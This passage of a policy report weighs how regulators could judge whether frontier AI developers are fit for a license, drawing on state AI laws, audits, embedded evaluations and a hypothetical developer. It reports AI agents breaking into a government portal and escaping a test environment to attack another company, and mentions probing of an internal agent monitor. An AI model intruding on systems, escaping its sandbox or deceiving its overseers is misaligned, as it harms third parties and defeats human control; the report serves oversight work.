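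New York and Illinois also come close to requiring a license. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York from 1 January 2027. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and a company that fails to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. This is registration rather than licensing, because the section gives officials no power to reject a statement based on the company's record.

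The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting officials demand documents and evaluate models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Developers can also sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators assess their models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

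These laws have produced few findings so far. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI violated SB 53 remains an allegation, and California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

### Incidents that developers need not report

SB 53 would probably not have required reports of some of the most revealing incidents of 2026. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control. The third is harm caused by a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

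A developer may have had serious incidents even if it has filed no mandatory reports. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, and on the known facts it did not deceive OpenAI, so the company probably had no duty to report the breach to California. If that duty had applied, the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia would have been almost twice California's limit. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to requiring a report because the agents escaped a test environment, but lawyers could still dispute whether the agents used deception and whether a test of hacking abilities was designed to provoke it.

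The reports that do exist can also mislead. A company that has 72 hours to report will get some facts wrong, and all three laws let it file an amended version, so officials should not treat a correction as a sign of dishonesty.

A licensing agency might not see the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its officials may, but need not, share them with the federal government. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so an official could not use it to assess one applicant. The simplest solution is to make applicants hand over every report they have filed. They should also supply the unredacted versions of their published safety documents, which SB 53 already requires them to keep for five years.

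### What an auditor needs to see

A company writes its own incident reports, whereas an auditor can check its claims against records the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argues that publishing more information cannot replace audits, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It calls for auditors to examine the whole company, with access to the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. This access would help settle several disputes about OpenAI, including how much computing power it gave to long-term safety research and whether its safety committee has ever stopped a release.

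Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, with auditors depending more on what the company tells them at the lower levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends level 2, which gives auditors more access, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. This admission is more credible because some contributors to the paper work for organizations that assess AI developers and would benefit from more auditing. For now, an audit can give an agency good evidence that a control exists and works, but it cannot establish that the company was honest with the auditor.

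Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

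The audit still has weaknesses as evidence of fitness. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The audit tests compliance with the developer's own framework, which may require little. The developer may redact the report before sending it to the state, so a licensing agency should ask for the full version, which the developer must keep until five years after the model's deployment ends. Even the full report may be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change.

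### How far developers have let outsiders in

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. Inspectors already work on site by legal right in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but evaluators of AI companies have so far needed an invitation.

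Anthropic issued the first invitation in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is encouraging evidence about access, but one person's review of part of one system is too narrow to show that the company as a whole is trustworthy.

METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The published conclusions about what the agents under investigation did are therefore less certain than the precise counts of agents and messages make them seem.

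Since then, Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement, and Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support without making specific commitments. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators any relevant information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. OpenAI's November arrangement falls short of this because it limits Apollo Research to agreed models and training periods.

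They also recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected its conclusions. A licensing agency could go further and ask for a list of every request the developer refused, with its reasons, which might reveal as much about the company's candor as the report itself.

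### Employees, journalists and campaigners

An employee can tell an agency what the company kept from its auditors. SB 53 forbids developers from preventing or punishing such disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the complaints with their directors every quarter, except any director accused in a complaint.

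The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A payroll clerk who discovered a false safety record would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also does not cover telling a journalist or an outside researcher, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October might not be protected for what they allegedly told someone outside the company. Their warnings to colleagues could be protected if those colleagues had authority to act on them.

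Whistleblowers often see only part of what happened and may have a grievance or a new job with a competitor. Their accounts still deserve attention, but a supervisor has reason to look for documents that confirm them. A supervisor can check an internal message with a date and a recipient against the company's own systems, which isn't possible with an employee's opinion that managers do not care about safety.

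Anyone can read press and campaign reports, but they usually prove little beyond what is in the documents they reproduce. Ten articles may all rest on one anonymous source, and a famous company attracts more coverage than an obscure one that behaves worse. Officials should use these reports to decide what to ask, much as the FCA used the crypto exchange's records about Paywiser.

### When the company that reports more looks worse

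An agency can avoid penalizing developers that report more if independent evaluators search for incidents themselves. Suppose one developer has reported 18 incidents and another 6. Evaluators search a random sample of each developer's logs and find ten incidents at each. The first developer had already reported nine of its ten, and the second had reported only one. The first developer's true total is then about 20 (18 divided by 0.9) and the second's about 60 (6 divided by 0.1). Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations in lakes.

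Ten incidents are too few to estimate the total precisely. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the second company could be reporting from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent of its incidents. But the first would be reporting at least 55 percent, so even this small check shows officials which company they can rely on to report. The estimated totals will be too low if the evaluators and the companies both find mainly the obvious incidents.

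Officials would then need to know why the second company's list was so short. If its internal records show that it had noticed the missing incidents, it concealed them. If it never noticed them, it needs better monitoring, and the agency could make that a condition of the license.

### Contracts and settlements that hide the facts

SB 53 limits agreements like the ones OpenAI once had departing staff sign. It forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and SB 315 has the same rule. Neither law has a similar rule for contracts between developers and outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that these contracts are usually individual agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

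An agency could solve most of this by requiring each applicant to sign a waiver that lets current and former employees, contractors and evaluators tell the agency anything. The agency would keep trade secrets confidential, and the waiver would be little burden to an honest company. If an applicant refused to sign, the agency would be in the FCA's position with Binance and could conclude that it would not get the information it needed.

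Settlements are harder to use as evidence. Under all three state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and a developer facing a $1 million fine has a strong reason to pay it without admitting anything. If the developer could later lose its license because of a finding, it would have an even stronger reason to settle, so a licensing statute that gives findings more weight could also make them rarer.

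When settling a case, the attorney general can insist on an agreed statement of facts, or on an internal investigation with a published report. General Tire admitted its bribery through such an investigation, which its settlement with the SEC required. The licensing agency can also ask the applicant whether each fact alleged in a settled case is true. The applicant would have to admit the fact, deny it and risk punishment for lying, or explain why it could not answer. If it denied the fact, the agency could hear the evidence and make its own finding.

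### Who has to prove what

The applicant should have to prove that its present controls work, since it runs them and holds the records. The agency should have to prove any specific accusation of past dishonesty, because a company cannot easily prove that it never misled anyone. SB 53 divides the burden of proof similarly when an employee sues over retaliation. The employee must first show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. In a licensing case, the agency could first have to show that a company gave officials false information, and the company would then have to prove that it made an honest mistake or has fixed the cause.

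American agencies generally need to show only that a fact is more likely true than not. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted that standard even for fraud charges that could end a person's career in the securities industry. But the proof an agency should require depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If refusing an honest developer would do three times as much harm as licensing a dishonest one, officials should refuse only when they are more than 75 percent sure of dishonesty. If inspecting an honest developer unnecessarily would do a tenth as much harm as failing to inspect a dishonest one, a probability of dishonesty of about 9 percent is enough to justify an inspection.

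By the same arithmetic, few companies could ever get a license if officials believe that a dishonest developer could cause a catastrophe. If licensing a dishonest developer would be ten times as harmful as refusing an honest one, a 9 percent chance that the applicant is dishonest would justify refusal. The estimate of harm would then decide the case, although it is probably the least certain number in the calculation. A statute should therefore set the standard of proof in advance, and "clear and convincing" seems right for refusing a license because of dishonesty. Officials could order inspections on much weaker evidence. They could also refuse an applicant that failed to prove its controls work, without accusing it of dishonesty.

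### Answering anonymous or secret evidence

An anonymous complaint is hard to answer because the company cannot question the source's motives or knowledge. The agency can often avoid this problem by using the complaint only as a lead. If an employee reports that managers changed a test result, officials can demand the original test logs, show them to the company, and base the decision on them, so the employee's identity no longer matters.

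If no document exists, the agency should at least tell the company what it allegedly did, when, and whom it misled. The company could submit written questions for an official to put to the source. This will not always protect the source, since describing a meeting of three people may identify one of them. In that case, the source should decide whether to go ahead, knowing what protection the law gives employees against retaliation.

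Classified evidence is harder still, because the company's lawyer may have clearance to read it but be unable to discuss it with the people who know the innocent explanation. The agency should not refuse a license on such evidence if it cannot disclose enough for the company to give a real answer. It could still use the evidence to decide where to send inspectors, who may find something that it can disclose.

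## How the cases differ and how a rule for AI could be written

Legislators writing a fitness test for frontier developers would have to borrow from other fields. The table compares the main decisions. Pentagon officials also judged whether they could trust a developer when they excluded Anthropic, although that was not a licensing decision.

| Case | Conduct at issue | Link to the licensed activity | Quality of evidence | Weight given to reform | Outcome |
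|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RKO, 1980–81 | Withheld facts about an investigation of its parent | Direct: a duty to the licensing agency | Strong: its own filings and its parent's admissions | None | Lost its Boston license |
| Ranbaxy, 2009 | False test results | Direct: the applications relied on them | The agency's own conclusion, years before a guilty plea | None so far: the plant is still on the list | Agency stopped reviewing data from one plant |
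| Deutsche Bank, 2015 | A subsidiary's fraud over interest rates | Disputed | Strong: an agreed guilty plea | Little required beyond the plea agreement | Kept its privilege |
| Uber, 2017–18 | Misleading answers and unreported crimes | Direct | Strong: Uber accepted the criticisms | Decisive | 15-month license |
| Uber, 2019–20 | Drivers using false photographs | Direct: passenger safety | Strong: Uber barely disputed the facts | Decisive, after outside checks | 18-month license |
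| Binance Markets, 2021 | Unanswered questions about its group | Direct: the regulator could not supervise it | Strong: its own replies | None: it obeyed the order but left the questions open | Could not use its permission |
| Paywiser, 2025 | Apparently false statements about its trading | Direct | Good but provisional: an exchange's records | Little: the concealment cast doubt on the repairs | Could not serve customers without consent |
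| Anthropic, 2026 | Open refusal of contract terms | Disputed | Weak: a memo with a factual error | Not considered | Excluded; two courts disagreed |

### What decided the outcomes

The companies that did worst had deprived the deciding agency of information it needed. The seriousness of the misconduct explains little of the difference in outcomes. Binance Markets lost the use of its permission although the regulator had not accused it of fraud. Deutsche Bank kept its privilege after a fraud that lasted nearly a decade, in which its traders deceived the people they traded with rather than the SEC.

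Uber had also misled its regulator, but by the time of each appeal hearing it had admitted the failures and given the court and Transport for London a full account of them. It won both appeals. Binance never supplied the missing answers, and RKO was still arguing on appeal that its statements had been technically correct. An agency can work with a company that misled it and then corrected the account, but it has little basis for a decision while facts are still missing.

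The outcomes also depended on how much business the company would lose if it were refused. RKO initially lost one station out of several, Ranbaxy could still sell drugs from other factories, and Binance Markets had no regulated business to lose. Uber would have lost one of its largest markets, and both courts let it keep operating. Paywiser is the exception, because the order could stop all its business. Eight prominent cases cannot prove that agencies spare large companies, but none is a precedent for closing a company as important as a frontier developer over its past conduct.

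### Where the cases conflict

The cases differ on the date as of which a company is judged. Uber could rely on reforms it made after the refusal, but RKO could not have, because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the FCC's 1980 decision. An AI statute could combine the two approaches by having courts judge a refusal on what the agency knew when it decided, while letting the company reapply as soon as it has new evidence of reform. The agency would then be the first to assess that evidence, and a company would gain less by delaying its reforms until an appeal.

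The cases also differ on intent, which mattered in Uber's second appeal but not under the FDA's policy or in the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic. A statute could allow a pause without proof of intent but require that proof before a license is refused for dishonesty.

Regulators also differ on whether to count an affiliate's conduct against a company. The FCA and the FCC counted what parents and affiliates had done, while the SEC let Deutsche Bank keep a privilege that it would otherwise have lost because of its subsidiary's crime. A frontier developer might keep its models, computing power and sales in separate companies. If the statute does not mention affiliates, the developer may apply through the company with the shortest history.

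### The Warren-Graham license

In July 2023, U.S. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a license that a company could lose because of its conduct. Their bill, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, would have created a five-member commission to regulate digital platforms, with an office to license the dominant ones. Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, called the bill the first outline of such an agency. She thought its definition of a platform would probably include generative AI tools, because it covers services that let users query large volumes of information.

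The license would have depended on a platform's sales and number of users. Lenhart notes that many supporters of licensing prefer to classify products by risk, although that can keep new companies out of the market. A size threshold suits a fitness test better than a product test because it identifies companies. But it would miss a developer that had trained a dangerous model and not yet built a popular service.

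The bill contains no fitness test for applicants. Under section 2602, the office "shall grant" a license to every operator of a platform that the commission designates as dominant. The main exception is for foreign applicants that threaten national security. A company's record would matter only under section 2603, which covers revocation and works as follows:

- The licensing office files a petition with the commission.
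- The company has 180 days to explain why revocation is not justified.
- The commission rules within 180 days of the company's response, or of the response deadline if that comes first.
- If the commission grants the petition, the company has 90 days to go to court.
- The office revokes the license one year after the ruling, or one year after the commission determines that the courts will not overturn it, whichever is later.

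If both sides used all their time, a company would keep its license for 725 days after the petition, and longer if anyone sued. The year's delay would give customers time to find other suppliers, but the section places no limits on the company in the meantime. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

The commission would have to consider whether the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it had failed to take steps to address the causes, such as dismissing the executives who oversaw the misconduct. The section never states that a petition must fail if one of these elements is missing, and it refers to an exception in a paragraph (4) that does not exist. The natural reading is still that the commission should find all the elements.

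On that reading, most broken promises would not count, because breaking a voluntary commitment is not usually illegal. A false promise to customers might violate consumer protection law, but the misconduct would also have to be repeated, egregious and harmful. Most of the companies in the table would have kept their licenses under this test. The FCA could not identify anyone harmed by Binance's silence, RKO concealed only one investigation, and Uber had begun to address the causes of its failures. Deutsche Bank comes closest to meeting the test, although it could have argued that the guilty plea and its aftermath dealt with the problem.

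The high threshold makes more sense given the penalty. A company that lost its license could not operate in the United States, and federal law would no longer treat it as a corporation. No sensible commission would revoke a license over a late report. Revocation was the only penalty tied to the license, although other parts of the bill provided for fines.

A lesser-known part of the Senate bill would be more useful for AI. It would require a company's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information security officer to certify jointly each year that the company was complying with the rules. An officer who knowingly made a false certification could face a fine of up to $10 million and five years in prison. An agency would then know who had vouched for what, which is hard to establish from corporate announcements.

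### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would place its strictest duties on developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire a licensed verifier, an independent organization that assesses whether their safeguards are adequate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

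The bill judges verifiers much more strictly than developers. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's license if its plan for assessing developers is materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in an important way, or if it loses its independence from the industry. A verifier can also lose its license if models it approved prove too risky, unless it reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A developer that misrepresents its safeguards in its response to an assessment faces a fine of up to $1 million a day but cannot lose permission to operate, because developers only have to register and do not need a license. The bill gives officials no power to reject a registration because of a company's record.

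A practical reason for the difference is that another verifier can replace one that closes. But a verifier depends on what the developer shows it, so the bill is strictest with the party that has less information. Congress could apply some of the same grounds to developers. A developer that published a materially misleading safety framework, or seriously departed from the one it published, would then risk losing permission to release new models.

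Some of the bill's reporting duties would still improve the evidence available for a fitness test. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even without the injury that the state laws require. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal might therefore have required a report within 72 hours, although the bill does not define loss of control. Developers would also have to publish their reasons for any important change to their safety frameworks within 30 days.

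The government could stop a developer only through an emergency order about a particular model. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find that developing or using the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same harm thresholds as in the state laws. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

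Such an order depends on the danger a model poses, so a developer's dishonesty is not a ground for one, and a scrupulous developer could still receive one. The order has to describe the practices that create the danger, so poor safeguards could matter, but only to the extent that they make that model dangerous.

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this power as the only means by which any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models in June, if officials were acting on such a risk. It would not have prevented the Pentagon's designation, because that was based on distrust of the company.

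### Anthropic's draft and the other bills

Anthropic's draft bill is similar but gives the government less power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model. Baker Botts mentions no provision about a developer's past conduct.

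The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is the bill that comes closest to using conduct as a trigger. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems offered to others. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

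None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, but not the bill's text. The original would have blocked new state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, while the revision would keep more protective state laws. This matters to a licensing agency because those state laws create much of the record it would use.

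Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act joined the list in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime under which the government must approve an advanced model before release. That makes it a license for models rather than companies. All of these bills lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. President Trump can still veto what it passes, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

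### One applicant under four rules

Larkfield is an invented frontier developer whose case shows how much the choice of rule matters. It once promised to have outsiders test every model before release. In January it withdrew the promise and published its reasons. In March its engineers discovered that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's computers. Larkfield had 15 days by law to report this but took 45. In June its directors tried to dismiss the chief executive, the staff revolted, and the whole board left. The chief executive stayed, and experienced new directors joined. Nobody was hurt, no court has ruled on any of this, and everything Larkfield told officials was true. In September it applies for a frontier license.

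The table adapts each rule to AI, so that a duty to report incidents takes the place of duties under, for example, communications law.

| Rule | Withdrawn promise | Late report | New board | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British suitability condition | Relevant, though Larkfield was open about it | Relevant to its openness with regulators | Officials would assess the directors and ask why the old ones left | A license if its answers satisfy officials |
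| FCC character policy of 1986 | Not relevant: it broke no law and deceived nobody | A violation, and much worse if deliberate | Not misconduct | A license, perhaps after a hearing about the delay |
| FDA integrity policy | Not relevant | Relevant only if it makes the application's data doubtful | Not relevant | The review continues |
| Section 2603 | Not illegal | Illegal, but a single harmless violation | Might count as a remedy | The license stands |

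Larkfield would probably get its license under all four, but only the British rule would make it explain all three events. British officials could ask what the departing directors had been worried about and refuse the license if Larkfield would not tell them. Under the FCC's policy, the case would depend almost entirely on why the report was late. If managers had forgotten the deadline, the delay would be an ordinary violation, but if they had held the report back until after a product launch, the agency could treat it as concealment.

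The results would differ more if Larkfield had applied 20 days after discovering the break-in and stated that it had reported every incident. British officials would have strong grounds to refuse, and so would the FCC if it found that Larkfield knew the statement was false. The FDA would stop relying on Larkfield's incident records until someone had checked them, whatever its managers had intended. Under section 2603 the license would still stand, because one false statement that hurt nobody is neither repeated nor significantly harmful. If the same statement appeared in an annual certification, the executives who signed it could go to prison while the company kept its license.

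The British rule handles the Larkfield case best because the three events reveal more together than separately. A company that gave up outside testing, reported an incident late and then lost every director who had challenged its chief executive may be weakening the checks on itself, or it may have had three unrelated problems. The FCC's and FDA's policies would exclude most of the facts that could help officials tell which is true. However, the British rule relies on officials' discretion, so a company would find the result much harder to predict than under the FCC's list.

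### From closer inspection to refusal

A statute can allow responses between granting a license and refusing one. The mildest is closer inspection. An openly withdrawn promise, a late safety report or several credible but unproven complaints could justify it, and officials would not need to decide that anyone was at fault. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment of a large developer after a critical safety incident. The argument for stronger measures is that inspectors mostly see what a company does while they are there. The argument against inspecting too readily is that few people have the skills for this work, so a month spent on a developer that missed one deadline leaves less time for one that reports nothing.

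A short license suits a company whose reforms look genuine but are new, as Uber's were in 2018. But a short period provides little evidence. Suppose a reformed company has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure each year, an unreformed one has a 50 percent chance, and every failure becomes public. If officials start out thinking the company is equally likely to be either, the probability that it has reformed is about 64 percent after one year without a failure and about 85 percent after three. A one-year license therefore needs frequent checks, or officials will know little more at renewal than they did at the start.

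Uber received a longer license after its lapse, so supporters of a stricter rule could reasonably want the same failure during a short license to lead to refusal unless the company can justify renewal. The main objection to short licenses is that a company that must seek renewal every year is easier to pressure politically than one that does so every five years. When the Warren-Graham bill appeared, a campaign run by CCIA (2023) warned of an agency used "at the political whims of the power players of the day."

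License conditions are suited to a known weakness that the company can repair. If its agents have escaped from tests, the agency can prohibit the most dangerous tests until an outsider has approved the new environment. If it reported an incident late, the agency can make a named officer responsible for reporting the next one directly to the agency. A company that broke its promises may also break its conditions, so the license should state the consequences of doing so. Conditions also tend to accumulate until officials are in effect running the company's research. The FRONTIER Act requires each emergency order to state what would end it, and every license condition could do the same.

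Suspending the review is appropriate when the agency cannot rely on something the application needs, as with Ranbaxy's test results, or when the applicant will not answer a relevant question. The suspension should cover only the doubtful evidence if the agency can separate it from the rest. The FDA found that fraud in one application often meant fraud in others, which is a reason to be stricter. A milder rule would set a deadline for ending the suspension. It could follow the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders, with an extension only if the applicant is causing the delay.

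Refusing a license requires stronger grounds, and the clearest is proof that the company deliberately misled the agency about something important and that the people responsible still control the company. The agency could also refuse an applicant that persistently withholds information or cannot show that its safeguards work, without finding that it was dishonest. No accusation against a real developer has yet met the standard for deliberate deception, and breaking a voluntary commitment would not meet it unless the company hid the breach from the agency.

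The best argument for automatic refusal after proven deception is that officials will otherwise find reasons to excuse the companies they most need. Large banks received waivers for years under a rule that looked automatic, so the statute would also have to limit waivers. The best argument for discretion is that refusal hurts employees and customers who deceived nobody, and may move the company's work to a country where the agency cannot see it. A workable compromise is to presume refusal after proven deception but allow a restricted license if the company removes those responsible and an outside body controls its releases. The agency would have to publish its reasons for any exception, and the company's importance to the government could not be one of them.
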